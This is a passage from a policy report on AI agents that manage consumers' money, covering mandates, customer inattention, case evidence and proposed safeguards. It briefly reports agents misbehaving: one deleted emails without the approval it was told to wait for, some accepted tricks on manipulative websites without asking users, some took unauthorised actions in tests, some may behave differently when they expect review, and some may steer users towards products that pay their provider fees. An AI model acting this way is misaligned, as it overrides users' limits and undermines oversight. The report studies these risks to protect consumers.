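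These records would settle some disputes. If the agent paid $150 for the shoes, the signed limit would show that it had exceeded its authority. A customer who had signed for that price couldn't easily deny it later. But under Regulation E, proving that the agent exceeded the limit may not get the customer's money back. The limit protects the customer more reliably if the shop or the bank checks it before the payment goes through and refuses any charge above it.

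A valid signature also shows only that someone used the customer's key to approve a particular text, not that the customer read or understood it. The agent drafts the intent mandate and may misunderstand the request, and the customer may miss the error. If the provider filled in a limit of $2,000 and the customer tapped "confirm" without looking, the signature would still be valid. It would be good evidence of express consent to the words on the screen, but weak evidence that the customer chose the limit.

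The signature on a mandate signed in March will still pass the mathematical check in June, even if the customer withdrew the mandate in April. Whoever accepts the mandate must therefore also check that it is still in force, for example in a shared register of withdrawals. If the customer also signed the withdrawal, and the bank had to consult the register before paying, the bank would know that the agent's authority had ended without asking the customer to prove it.

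## Whether people notice when an agent stops serving them

The right to switch off an agent is of little use to customers who don't know it has become bad, and they may not find out for years.

### How a good agent becomes a poor one

An agent that suited its user at the start can stop doing so for at least four reasons.

| What changes | Example with a savings agent | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
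| The provider's incentives | The provider signs a referral deal, and the agent starts to prefer accounts that pay a fee | Interest still arrives, but less than before |
| The model | An update makes the agent worse at forecasting bills, so it leaves too much in checking | The same app, with a slightly larger idle balance |
| The sellers' tactics | A bank designs its website so that agents pick its premium account | A new account with a monthly charge and a plausible reason for it |
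| The customer's needs | The customer loses a job and needs more cash within reach | An agent doing exactly what they once asked |

After the Wealthfront fund and Schwab cash cases, changed incentives are the most familiar problem, but a changed model can be harder to spot. Mills notes that some models keep learning after release, so an agent's behaviour may shift without any update for the provider to announce. Models can also give different answers to similar questions, so a customer who sees an odd transfer can't easily tell whether the agent has got worse or is just varying as it normally does.

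An agent can stop serving a customer because the customer's needs have changed, without anyone having done anything wrong. An agent told to leave £500 in checking will keep leaving £500 after the customer has a child or loses a job, and no test of the software would find a fault.

### Sellers can steer agents

Companies design websites to influence people, and some of the same designs influence AI agents. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery shop, where each chose one product in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some saw an ordinary shop, some saw one with a default, and the rest saw one with a social-influence cue.

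Both the default and the social cue changed what the agents bought. Having the models do more step-by-step reasoning made the agents less likely to follow the default, mainly with the companies' flagship models, but more likely to follow the social cue, mainly with their smaller ones. A bank that wanted agents to pick its account might therefore need a ticked box for one model and a "most popular" badge for another.

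Tang and colleagues built manipulative websites that can do more harm than a preselected brand of pasta, because people can lose money or privacy. They tested six agents on 16 kinds of trick and recorded separately whether each agent mentioned the trick in its written reasoning and whether it avoided the trick. The agents often missed the trick, and even when they spotted it, they tended to put finishing the task first.

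One of these agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to subscribe to a content creator. It agreed to personalised advertising, which it mistook for a required step, without checking with the user. A user who looked at the result would have seen a finished task, and a log entry reading "subscribed" would have been true. Newer models may recognise more tricks, but the grocery experiment suggests that better reasoning alone won't make agents immune to them.

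The pressure came from a website in both experiments. Neither tested an agent whose provider earns a fee for recommending a sponsored product. That would probably be harder to catch, because there may be no ticked box or badge for the user to see.

### The odds of getting out

Suppose an agent keeps a customer's £6,000 savings in the best account on the market, which pays 5%. After an update, the agent moves the money to an account that pays 3.4%. The fault costs the customer £8 a month, as the interest falls from £25 to £17.

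The fault ends when the customer looks at what the agent is doing, recognises the problem and leaves. Suppose the chance of looking in any month is 0.25. The chance that a customer who looks will recognise the problem is 0.2, since £17 of interest doesn't look like a mistake. The chance that a customer who recognises it will leave that month is 0.3, because people put such chores off. The chance that all three happen in one month is:

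0.25 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.015

At that rate the fault lasts 1 ÷ 0.015 months on average, which is about 67 months, and costs £533.

| What improves | Chance of leaving each month | Average length of the fault | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | 67 months | £533 |
| The customer looks every month | 6% | 17 months | £133 |
| A clear comparison raises the chance of recognition to 0.8 | 6% | 17 months | £133 |
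| Everyone who recognises the fault leaves at once | 5% | 20 months | £160 |

Because the three chances multiply, a clear comparison helps as much here as getting the customer to look four times as often, and is much less trouble for the customer. The monthly report would need one extra line showing the £25 that the best comparable account would have paid.

Some customers do far worse than the average. With nothing improved, about 40% still have the fault after five years and 16% after ten.

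Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because they treat every customer and every month alike. Someone who read the report in March and saw nothing wrong will probably see nothing wrong in April, and some people never look. If half of the customers have a 0.5 chance of looking each month and the other half never do, the average chance is still 0.25, but the average loss over the first ten years rises from £446 to £610. Those who never look lose £960 each, and a better report wouldn't reduce their loss.

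### How often people look

Subscriptions give the best idea of how often people reconsider something that runs by itself. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large US payment card network to study ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. A subscription renews in most months if the subscriber does nothing, but when a card expires or goes missing, it usually ends unless the subscriber enters the new card's details.

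About 2 of every 100 original subscribers dropped out in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 around the time of a card replacement. Nothing about the service had changed, so many of these people had presumably stopped wanting it some time earlier. Their spending on the account at grocery shops and petrol stations soon returned to normal, so they don't seem to have simply switched to another card.

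If inattention explains the pattern, the average chance that a subscriber reconsiders in a given month is 18%, ranging from about 4% to 50% across the ten services. Einav and colleagues estimate that this inattention raises the services' revenue by an average of 87% over what they would earn if the same subscribers were attentive every month. Subscribers to one service stayed for an average of 14.2 months, when attentive ones would have left after 3.9. In the same model, requiring subscribers to decide again every six months whether to stay would remove 45% of the extra revenue.

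The card records can't rule out that people knew they were paying for something they didn't want but found cancelling too much trouble. A model that assumes this fits the data nearly as well as one based on inattention. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger force, though they call the evidence circumstantial. It includes a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

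The example's 0.25 chance of looking is therefore plausible but a little high. At 0.18, the fault would last 93 months and cost £741. Subscribers also have an easier job, because once they remember that they pay for a streaming service, they know whether they still watch it, whereas savings customers have to know what other accounts pay.

An agent that moves money every week gives its user more chances to remember it than a monthly charge does. But a bank's own agent has no card on file that can expire, so its customers would not get the accidental prompt that led many subscribers to cancel.

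### A fault that left no trace

Checking an account more often doesn't help clients notice a problem that the account doesn't show. Betterment, a US robo-adviser, offered clients tax-loss harvesting. Its software sold investments that had fallen in value, creating a loss that could reduce the client's tax bill, and bought similar investments to replace them.

Betterment told clients that it scanned their accounts every day for losses that could reduce their taxes. In January 2016 it began scanning on alternate days because of limits on trading volume, and it didn't return to daily scans until April 2019, according to Financial Planning. Two coding errors also stopped the service from working for some enrolled clients. Betterment also didn't disclose a restriction that affected clients who combined one of its portfolios with another firm's. The SEC found that these problems affected more than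 25,000 accounts and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits.

Most clients lost very little. The change to alternate days cost $1.9 million across 25,000 accounts, an average of $76 each, or about $2 a month. PLANADVISER reports that Betterment expected the median payout to be less than $100. The coding errors cost roughly 700 accounts another $1 million, or around $1,400 each, but these larger losses were no easier to notice, because statements don't show sales that never took place. To catch the fault, a client would have had to find a day when an investment had dipped far enough to be worth selling, and then check whether the software had sold it.

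Betterment said the problem involved less than 1% of the losses it had harvested since 2014. If so, most clients were probably still better off with the service and would have had even less reason to suspect anything. The firm agreed to pay a $9 million penalty and to compensate the affected clients, according to the SEC. Clients who had never noticed the loss were due to get some of the money back, but only because a regulator had examined what the software did.

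A savings agent could fail in the same way by checking the market once a month instead of once a day. It would still find good accounts, just later. The provider would save on computing costs, and no transfer in the customer's log would look wrong.

### Swedish savers who stayed

Savers sometimes stay in a fund even when a change to it is public. Since 2000, Swedish workers have been able to choose funds for part of their compulsory pension saving, and the money of those who don't choose goes into a state-run default fund. *When Nudges Are Forever* (Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu, 2018) covers the choices of all 7.3 million savers up to 2016.

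In 2010, the government allowed the default fund to buy more shares with borrowed money, up to 50 kronor for every 100 kronor of savings. At that limit, a 40% fall in share prices would cost savers 60% of their money, before interest on the loan. The fund had also changed its mix of investments over the years. Yet only about 300 savers in every million moved out after these changes, according to *The lasting impact of pension nudges* (2018).

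Leaving would have involved little risk. Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More* notes that savers could have moved to a fund almost identical to the original default. The plan had once barred anyone who left the default from returning, but changed that rule in 2009.

Some savers may have welcomed the borrowing, since it also raises the expected return. The records don't distinguish them from people who never heard about it. But Cronqvist and colleagues think informed citizens would be unlikely to choose a fund with so much borrowing. It is also hard to believe that 99.97% of savers had weighed the new risk and accepted it.

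In January 2017, journalists began to report that officials at the fund company Allra had made deals to benefit themselves. At the time, 123,217 savers, none of them in the default fund, had about $2 billion in Allra's funds. In the week after the allegations, 1.4% of these savers sold.

Waiting was defensible at that stage because the allegations might have been false. But in March, Allra's auditor, Deloitte, reported the company to the authorities and then resigned. The government also stopped new savers from joining the funds. A month after Deloitte's report, only 32% of the savers had left, according to Chicago Booth.

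*Financial fraud and individual investment behavior* (Hagen and Malisa, 2022) found that two-thirds of savers affected by a fraud failed to move their money. Those who stayed were younger on average, had lower socioeconomic status and were more influenced by defaults. Information from the government helped, but was far from fully effective.

Most of the victims had ended up in expensive, poorly performing funds through a financial adviser they paid by subscription. These savers most resemble the users of an AI agent. They had paid someone else to deal with their pension, so many may have assumed that the adviser would also tell them when to leave the fund.

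The thesis *Pensions, retirement behaviour and financial fraud victimisation* examined how savers' intelligence related to their investments with six companies that Sweden expelled from the plan. More intelligent savers were less likely to invest with these companies. Those who did invest were more likely than others to leave after the fraud came out, but not before. Intelligence seems to have helped people act on bad news but not detect a problem in a fund they already owned, so more intelligent users may be no better than others at noticing that an agent has changed.

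### A million accounts and a failure letter

Swedish savers could have missed the news, but Australia made poor default funds notify their members directly. In 2021 the country's pension regulator, APRA, ran its first performance test, which covered 76 default products. The 13 that failed had to send their members a letter that disclosed the result and advised them to consider moving their savings to a better product.

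The failed products had one million accounts. Within a few months, members had closed fewer than 68,000 of them, or about 7%. The closed accounts held 4.2% of the money, an average of about A$32,000 each, compared with A$52,000 across all the accounts. People with larger balances were apparently less likely to leave, even though APRA warned that the difference between a top product and a poor one can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars over a working life.

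The count was taken early, so more members may have left later. But it also includes accounts that people closed for other reasons, such as combining several pensions into one, so fewer than 7% had left because of the letter.

Anyone who read the letter should have learned that their fund had failed. They still had to pick a new product from a large market, the sort of decision that held back Roshan's employees in Afghanistan. The letters may also have been less clear than they should have been, because the failed funds sent them. Super Consumers Australia, a consumer group, found that some funds used the letters to talk up their performance.

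The Swedish thesis estimated the effect of the pension agency's information letters by comparing areas that received them at different times. The letters caused only a little extra trading, but savers who changed their funds in response paid lower fees and earned better returns in the following years.

The Australian test may have done more for savers by putting pressure on the funds. Super Consumers Australia reported that over half of the funds that failed were merging or changing who managed their investments, and that most of the others had at least cut their fees. By August 2026, 98% of default products passed, according to APRA's *The 2026 annual superannuation performance test* (2026). That pass rate overstates the improvement if funds have learned to tailor their investments to the test. Still, members who ignored the letter could benefit from a fee cut or a merger.

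A similar test would be harder to run on AI agents. A pension product has one record of returns, which anyone can compare with a benchmark. An agent may treat each customer differently, and a version that passes the test may be replaced within months.

### When the agent writes the report

AI agents could make every step of noticing easier. An agent can compare accounts, switch between them, report each month and answer questions at any hour. It might also catch a change in the customer's needs. Mills expects agents to use more information about their users than financial firms have before, so an agent could see that a salary had stopped arriving and ask whether the old instructions still made sense.

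However, the agent or its provider usually writes the report. The customer whose £6,000 earns 3.4% could receive any of these messages:

- "Your agent earned you £17 this month."
- "Your agent earned you £16.50 more than your checking account would have."
- "The best comparable account would have paid you £8 more this month."

All three are true if the checking account pays 0.1%, but only the last would help the customer recognise the fault. A provider with a referral deal has a reason to send one of the others, just as the failed Australian funds had a reason to emphasise their better results. An AI can also tailor the good news to each customer, for example by mentioning that the interest has paid for a train ticket home.

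More frequent reports could make problems harder to notice if people stop reading the reports, as some programmers have done with permission requests. A customer who already gets a message after every transfer may not open the one that shows a problem.

Mills warns that even inside financial firms, where checking the AI is someone's job, human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. An ordinary customer is likely to have all three problems.

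Approvers are more likely than observers to catch the move to the 3.4% account, because the agent has to propose it first. If the request shows both interest rates, the mistake is obvious. An observer would have to find the transfer in a log afterwards. But if the agent ignored a better new account, it would send no request, and the approver would have no more warning than the observer. Betterment's clients, for example, could not have approved or refused a sale that the software never attempted.

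### Trusting an agent one helped to make

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) suggests that helping to design an agent could make people worse at judging it. Fell worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents that would represent their preferences about energy use at home. Each person filled in a survey about their values, personality and household, and an AI used the answers to write a description of them. They then corrected the description in an interview and tried out the agent.

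Most participants felt that their agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. Fell then separately asked the participants and their agents the same questions, on subjects such as charging an electric car and accepting interruptions to the power supply. The agents' answers matched the participants' only some of the time, and were more similar to one another, more decisive and more abstract.

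Fell calls this kind of participation an "overtrust engine" because it can raise people's trust while hiding the mismatch. The study was too small to establish how common this is, and it had no comparison group that received a ready-made agent, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. But the concern is reasonable for money too. Few people have settled views about household energy, and probably few have them about how much cash to keep for unexpected bills, so it is hard for them to tell whether an agent is reporting their preferences or giving them new ones.

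If spending an evening setting up a savings agent made the user half as likely to check on it, the fault in the example would last 133 months on average and cost £1,067. The setup could still be worthwhile if it made the agent suit the user better, but the user's confidence would be poor evidence that it had.

People are at least wary of letting an AI act for them. All of Fell's participants initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers after seeing how each replied to everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rejected all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act for them.

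The advisers differed in whether they shared the participant's values, reached the decision those values favoured, or did both. For instance, an adviser might agree with a parent who wants to turn down a promotion to spend time with their children, but only because this would leave the parent free for a bigger offer later. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. That preference weakened when they considered using the same advisers for new tasks.

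A financial agent can do the right thing for the wrong reason, which can make it hard for customers to notice when it stops serving them. Suppose the best savings account in January also pays the agent's provider a referral fee. An agent that looks for the best rate and an agent that looks for the fee would both choose it, and a customer who checked the result would be satisfied with either. In June a better account appears that pays no fee, and only the agent looking for the best rate moves the money. By then the customer has had five months of good results. Earlier research cited by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues found that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

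### Who is really in charge

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. According to Park's summary of their argument in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A manager who signs whatever an assistant puts forward has formal authority, but the assistant has much of the real authority. Park argues that an AI system can gain real authority in the same way, by choosing which options to present and how to describe the trade-offs.

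The savings customer has full formal authority, since they can overrule the agent or switch it off at any time. But they learn about the market from the agent and act when it suggests something, so real authority has passed to the agent and its provider. In the example, the customer has a 1.5% chance of using their formal authority to end the fault in any given month.

People delegate so they can stop gathering information, and that is reasonable in itself. A customer who had to research every account to keep real authority might as well not have an agent. The danger is that the customer may be unable to take that authority back when the agent's interests diverge from their own.

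A customer who notices that an agent leans towards certain products and tells it to stop may get only part of the change they asked for. Park points out that the company behind a model sets limits on its recommendations that users can't see or renegotiate, and that these limits may change over time. In tests on business decisions, Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow values such as honesty and safety. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Many such limits exist for good reasons, and Park didn't test savings agents.

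Information from a source the provider doesn't control would give the customer back some real authority. The customer could ask another company's AI whether £17 a month is a good return on £6,000, and would probably get a useful answer in seconds. Betterment's clients had nothing so convenient. But a second AI can't do much for a customer who never thinks to ask, and it may miss the same things as the first if both run on similar models.

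## Settings and agent conduct that protect inattentive users

Some customers will never check their agent, so the most useful safeguards are those that work without the customer's attention. Each has a drawback, usually that it prevents some of the good the agent could have done.

### Starting with few powers

An agent can start with very limited powers and gain more only when its user grants them. Consumer Reports' *Principle 6*, part of a standard for financial AI products, takes this approach. Users must explicitly authorise an agent to act alone, for a defined purpose and period. The product may not widen that authority by itself, even if the user's behaviour suggests they would agree.

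The limit has to be technical, because an agent might ignore an instruction. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails anyway. An agent without the ability to delete emails could not have done this. A bank can't easily impose such a limit on an outside agent that logs in with the customer's password. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry short-lived credentials that show the bank who the customer is, who runs the agent and what the agent may do.

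Smartphones show the risk of delaying protections for users. Early versions of the iPhone and Android systems let apps access much of a user's data. Apple and Google restricted access only after several years, a series of privacy scandals and action by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Genasci Smith and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to data and tools, because it makes authorisation checks optional.

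The main objection to narrow powers is that inertia also tends to stop customers from widening them. Suppose a customer has £6,000 earning 0.1%, and the agent can only suggest moving it to an account that pays 5%. The customer misses out on £294 a year in interest until they act on the suggestion. Once a customer has agreed to use a savings agent, its starting powers should therefore cover the safe part of the job, such as moving money between instant-access accounts in the customer's own name.

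### Spending limits and reversible actions

A limit on each payment does little by itself. An agent that can spend £200 at a time could empty a £4,000 account with 20 payments in one day, whereas a monthly limit of £600 would stop it after three. But a user who never checks the account could still lose £600 a month, or £7,200 over a year. A limit can also be too low to cover legitimate bills, such as rent of £900 when the limit is £600.

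Some companies have ruled out the riskiest actions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the agent needed the user's approval for purchases, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to the FinRegLab report *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025). Refusing transfers keeps the agent from sending someone's savings to a stranger, but also from moving them to a better account. Consumer Reports prefers limits on value and frequency, with human review of the largest or least reversible actions. Its standard lists requirements but includes no test of how much money they would save people.

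Spending limits guard against sudden losses but not slow ones, so they would not catch an agent that costs its user £8 a month in lost interest.

Making actions reversible also helps, but a 24-hour "undo" button is of little use to someone who checks the account twice a year. Actions that stay reversible are safer. A customer can take money out of an instant-access account whenever they notice a problem, but may have to pay a penalty to leave a two-year bond early.

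### Mandates that expire

Consumer Reports wants every open-ended mandate to expire after a set period unless the user renews it. The best evidence on this kind of rule comes from newspaper subscriptions. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports an experiment with 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in 2018. Each reader received a random offer of a two- or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and the others ended unless the reader renewed. The full price eventually reached €34.99 a month, and readers had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel.

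| Outcome | Effect of automatic renewal, compared with automatic cancellation |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Share of days on which readers had a subscription, in the months after the trial | 20% to 38% higher at first, but lower after about a year |
| Readers who subscribed at some point in the 20 months after the trial | 7% fewer |
| Readers who subscribed at any point, including the trial | 23% fewer |

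Miller and colleagues estimate that subscribers on automatic renewal who no longer wanted the newspaper had an 85% chance of failing to cancel in any given month. At that rate, an unwanted subscription lasts nearly seven months on average, and 14% of people still have it after a year. Those who kept unwanted subscriptions hardly used the newspaper's website.

Many other readers seem to have expected this and refused the offer. In the model that Miller and colleagues fitted to the results, between 83% and 92% of the people prone to inertia knew that they were. The newspaper lost subscribers through automatic renewal, but its revenue was about 2.5 cents per reader higher, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by the sixteenth month. A company could therefore reasonably prefer either policy. Fewer than one reader in 200 ever subscribed, so the results describe a small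 minority.

Expiry is riskier with a savings agent than with a newspaper subscription. Readers who miss the newspaper return to its website and see a prompt to renew at the paywall, so Miller and colleagues assume that inertia doesn't stop them from renewing. Someone whose savings agent has expired may not notice for months.

When a customer ignores the renewal request, the damage depends on what happens to the money. If the bank moves £6,000 back to a checking account that pays 0.1%, the customer earns £6 a year. A good agent would have earned them £300, and even the faulty agent from the earlier example, which chose an account paying 3.4%, would have earned them £204. This expiry rule would hurt the customers it was meant to protect. If the money instead stays where it is and the agent stops moving it, the customer loses only what later moves would have gained.

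When its authorization expires, an agent that pays bills should keep paying regular bills to companies it has paid before, lose the power to do anything new, and keep reminding the customer. If it stopped paying altogether, a forgetful customer could end up with late fees or lose their insurance. Continuing these payments makes the expiry less protective, because the agent might go on paying for something the customer no longer wants, but a missed insurance payment can cost far more than an unwanted subscription.

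### Asking again after a change

A mandate can also lapse in part when the provider changes the model, the fees or the company's owner. This differs from an ordinary notice in how it treats people who don't reply. Suppose a provider asks its 1,000 customers to accept a fee increase from £3 to £5 a month, and 100 agree, 50 refuse and 850 ignore the message. If silence counts as acceptance, the provider gains £1,900 a month. If silence leaves the old fee in place, it gains £200 a month and has a strong reason to explain why the new service is worth more.

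Notices alone do little to protect inattentive users. Swedish pension savers, for example, kept their fund after it started to borrow. Consumer Reports' standard, including *Principle 7*, goes further, and its section on control forbids contracts that let a provider change the terms unilaterally.

AI models change constantly, so asking customers to approve every update would produce the approval fatigue seen among programmers. Customers who didn't reply might also be stuck with an old model that has a security flaw. The provider should therefore install security fixes without asking, and ask for consent again only for changes that raise the cost, widen the agent's powers or alter whom it favours. The provider shouldn't be the only one to judge which updates do that.

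### Outside benchmarks and independent tests

If the monthly report compares an agent's results with a benchmark, the provider shouldn't choose the benchmark. Almost any agent looks excellent compared with the low national average for US savings accounts. The comparison must also be between accounts with similar terms, or agents will favor short-lived introductory rates and accounts that lock money away. Such comparisons work much less well for investments, where a higher return may only reflect higher risk.

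A benchmark protects people who don't read reports only if falling behind it triggers some action. For example, the provider might have to fix the problem or refund the difference when an agent stays more than one percentage point behind for three months. The customer whose agent chose the 3.4% account would then lose £24 before the provider had to act, instead of the average of £533 in the earlier example.

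Independent testing can protect people who take no part in it. A tester could repeatedly offer an agent two accounts that are equally good for the customer, with a referral fee attached to one of them at random. An agent that ignores the fee should choose the fee-paying account in about 500 of 1,000 trials. If it chose that account 700 times, the tester would have good evidence of steering that no single customer could find. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) begins to develop a legal framework for evaluating agents along these lines, based on loyalty that outsiders can observe.

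A regulator could then make the provider correct the agent for all its users. The Australian performance tests worked partly this way, since funds that failed cut their fees even for members who ignored the letters. Mills also wants the FCA to use AI to monitor outcomes across many firms almost as they happen, because a change in a widely used model may look trivial to each firm.

Tests are expensive to repeat for every new version, and providers may design agents to pass them. Quick and colleagues cite some evidence that AI systems perform differently when they expect a human to review their work. Testers would therefore need to use accounts that look like those of real customers.

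### What an agent should volunteer

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants its Claude models to be "genuinely helpful" to the people they work with or on behalf of, and to avoid deceptive actions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the purpose of the company's rules, argues that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it.

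These aims are easy to apply when the agent works only for its user, but harder when a bank builds a savings agent on one of these models. The model then works for both the bank and the customer, and what helps one may cost the other money. The AI company also has interests: Anthropic explains in the constitution that commercial success pays for its research, and *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* includes the question of how Claude should take the company's interests into account. A company's rules describe how it intends agents to behave, but agents may behave differently. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases.

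If a user asks for the best account, the agent should tell them when a rival bank's is cheaper, because staying silent defeats the purpose of the agent. It should be held to a higher standard than a shop assistant, whom nobody expects to send customers to another shop, because a shop assistant doesn't have permission to move the customer's money and the customer knows that other shops exist. Consumer Reports proposes a "duty of vigor", under which a product must actively tell people about rights and options relevant to them. Mills thinks banks have weak incentives to do this unless regulation, competition or customers' expectations push them. At the least, a bank's agent that considers only the bank's own accounts should say so whenever it recommends one.

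An agent should also check with the customer when its mandate looks out of date, for example because a salary has stopped arriving. It could pause transfers into savings while it waits for an answer, but it should not assume the customer needs a loan and apply for one. A sensible rule is that an agent may reduce its own activity based on a guess but needs permission to expand it. But pausing a bill payment could do harm, so the agent should pause only actions that the customer can safely go without. The guess itself may be sensitive. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that agents can infer illness, cognitive decline or financial distress from data that people shared for other reasons.

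If the provider gains from a choice, the user should learn this when the agent makes it. Consumer Reports asks companies to disclose a conflict at the point where it matters most, not only at sign-up. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough, since it helps only users who have the time and skill to judge it and an alternative to switch to. An inattentive user would see a label such as "we earn £40 from this account" too late, after the agent had already acted.

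Mills warns that users may become less able to question an agent or to cope if it fails. Explanations may not prevent this. Quick and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which the FCA gave people an automated tool for paying off several debts. People whose version explained its decisions did no better when they later had to divide up the payments themselves. If an agent stops working, a current list of bills, due dates and accounts would probably be more useful to its user than an explanation of its past decisions.

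### A duty of loyalty

Several organisations have proposed ways to keep agents on their users' side.

| Source | What it proposes | Who would put it into effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | The customer's financial interest comes first, and the company takes no payments that would steer the agent | Companies that adopt the standard |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | A legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop agents or offer them to the public | The US Congress and regulators |
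| Quick and colleagues | Better interfaces, monitoring and independent testing | Companies, with regulators' help |
| Mills | Verifiable mandates, identities for agents and clear liability, built on existing rules | The FCA, working with industry |

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to compensate anyone with. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users against their interests, use data only for the user's task unless the user agreed to more, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would cover only the delegated task. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't want to leave enforcement to private lawsuits, because users rarely see that an agent has steered them and usually lose too little to sue.

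An earlier proposal to make digital platforms "information fiduciaries", with similar duties to their users, never became law. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that it failed because platforms lacked a defined purpose, real delegation by users, and user vulnerability created by trust. A savings agent appears to involve all three.

The hardest cases are those in which the customer gains, but less than they could. The agent in the invented app, for example, uses the bank's own savings account although a rival pays more. The bank would fail Consumer Reports' standard, under which the agent should favour the customer whenever the bank can't remove a conflict of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues would forbid steering that "materially" undermines the user's interests, but the bank could argue that a customer who is $160 better off has suffered no material harm by missing another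 $85. A law would have to specify whether to compare the agent's results with doing nothing or with the best available option. The second comparison protects customers better, but a bank that must send deposits to its rivals may decide not to offer a free agent.

In Britain, Mills would mostly rely on existing rules, such as the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, is less confident in current law. It found significant legal gaps in all four scenarios it studied involving advanced AI assistants, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*. Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes the institute's warning that the law of England and Wales offers "insufficient protection". Mills recommends developing standards for agents through open finance, a project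 to let customers share their financial data between firms, but accepts that people may start using agents before the standards are ready.

### Do safeguards keep out the people who need agents most?

Every extra step before an agent can act will lose some users. Suppose 100 people would each gain £120 a year from an agent that takes five safety steps to set up. If a tenth of those remaining give up at each step, 59 finish, and the total annual gain falls from £12,000 to about £7,100. The people who give up may well be those with the most to gain. In the FCA's test of the debt tool, people with lower financial literacy benefited most. People who distrusted algorithms were more likely to override the tool, and saved less as a result.

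Mills adds that a bank worried about liability may insist on confirming every step with the customer, which removes most of the benefit of delegating. Consumer Reports' standard could have a similar effect if companies read it strictly. It requires explicit confirmation before an AI carries out a transaction and an explanation of the product's powers, triggers and limits each time it acts alone.

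This is a good argument against safeguards that require effort from the customer, but a much weaker one against testing, spending limits and duties of loyalty, which require none. There is little sign that protection itself puts people off, and some safeguards may even attract them. Newspaper readers were far more willing to start a trial that would end automatically, and 67% of the people in Mills's survey were concerned about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong. However, survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people who struggle with money may read a contract less carefully than those newspaper readers did.

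### Defaults for a saver and a borrower

Two hypothetical customers have each agreed to use an agent but will probably never open its settings. One is a saver who has £20,000, a steady salary and no debts, and dislikes risk. The other is a borrower who has an irregular income, owes £2,000 on a credit card that charges 24% a year, and often has less than £150 left before payday.

| Setting | Cautious saver | Overstretched borrower |
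|---|---|---|
| Main task | Find better rates for spare cash | Prevent missed payments and overdraft charges |
| Allowed without asking | Moves between insured, instant-access accounts in the saver's name | Regular bills and minimum card payments, at roughly their usual amounts |
| Money left in checking | £3,000 | Everything, unless the borrower approves a transfer |
| Needs approval | Investing, or locking money away | Extra card payments, new payees and any new borrowing |
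| If a payment would empty the account | Move money back from savings | Warn the borrower early and offer to contact the company or a debt adviser |
| After a year without renewal | Leave the money where it is and stop moving it | Keep paying regular bills, do nothing new and keep asking |

The saver loses little if the agent stops. Leaving £17,000 for a year in an account that pays half a percentage point less than the best one costs the saver £85. The bigger danger is that the agent takes risks in search of a higher return, so the default allows only safe accounts.

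The saver's settings would harm the borrower. Moving £100 into an account that pays 5% earns about 42p a month, while £100 of card debt costs £2 a month. A single £12 late fee would exceed two years of that interest. Putting the £100 towards the card would save more than the account earns, but the borrower might need the money for food the next week, so the agent should ask first. It also shouldn't promote loans when the balance is low. Quick and colleagues report that critics have accused some personal finance apps of promoting cash advances at such times.

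A bank could use a customer's account to guess which settings they need, but it might mistake a careful person with savings elsewhere for someone in financial trouble. It would do better to ask during setup what debts the customer has and how much cash they need within reach. If a saver loses their job, the agent can immediately stop moving money into savings, but it should ask before taking over bill payments for a customer with debts.
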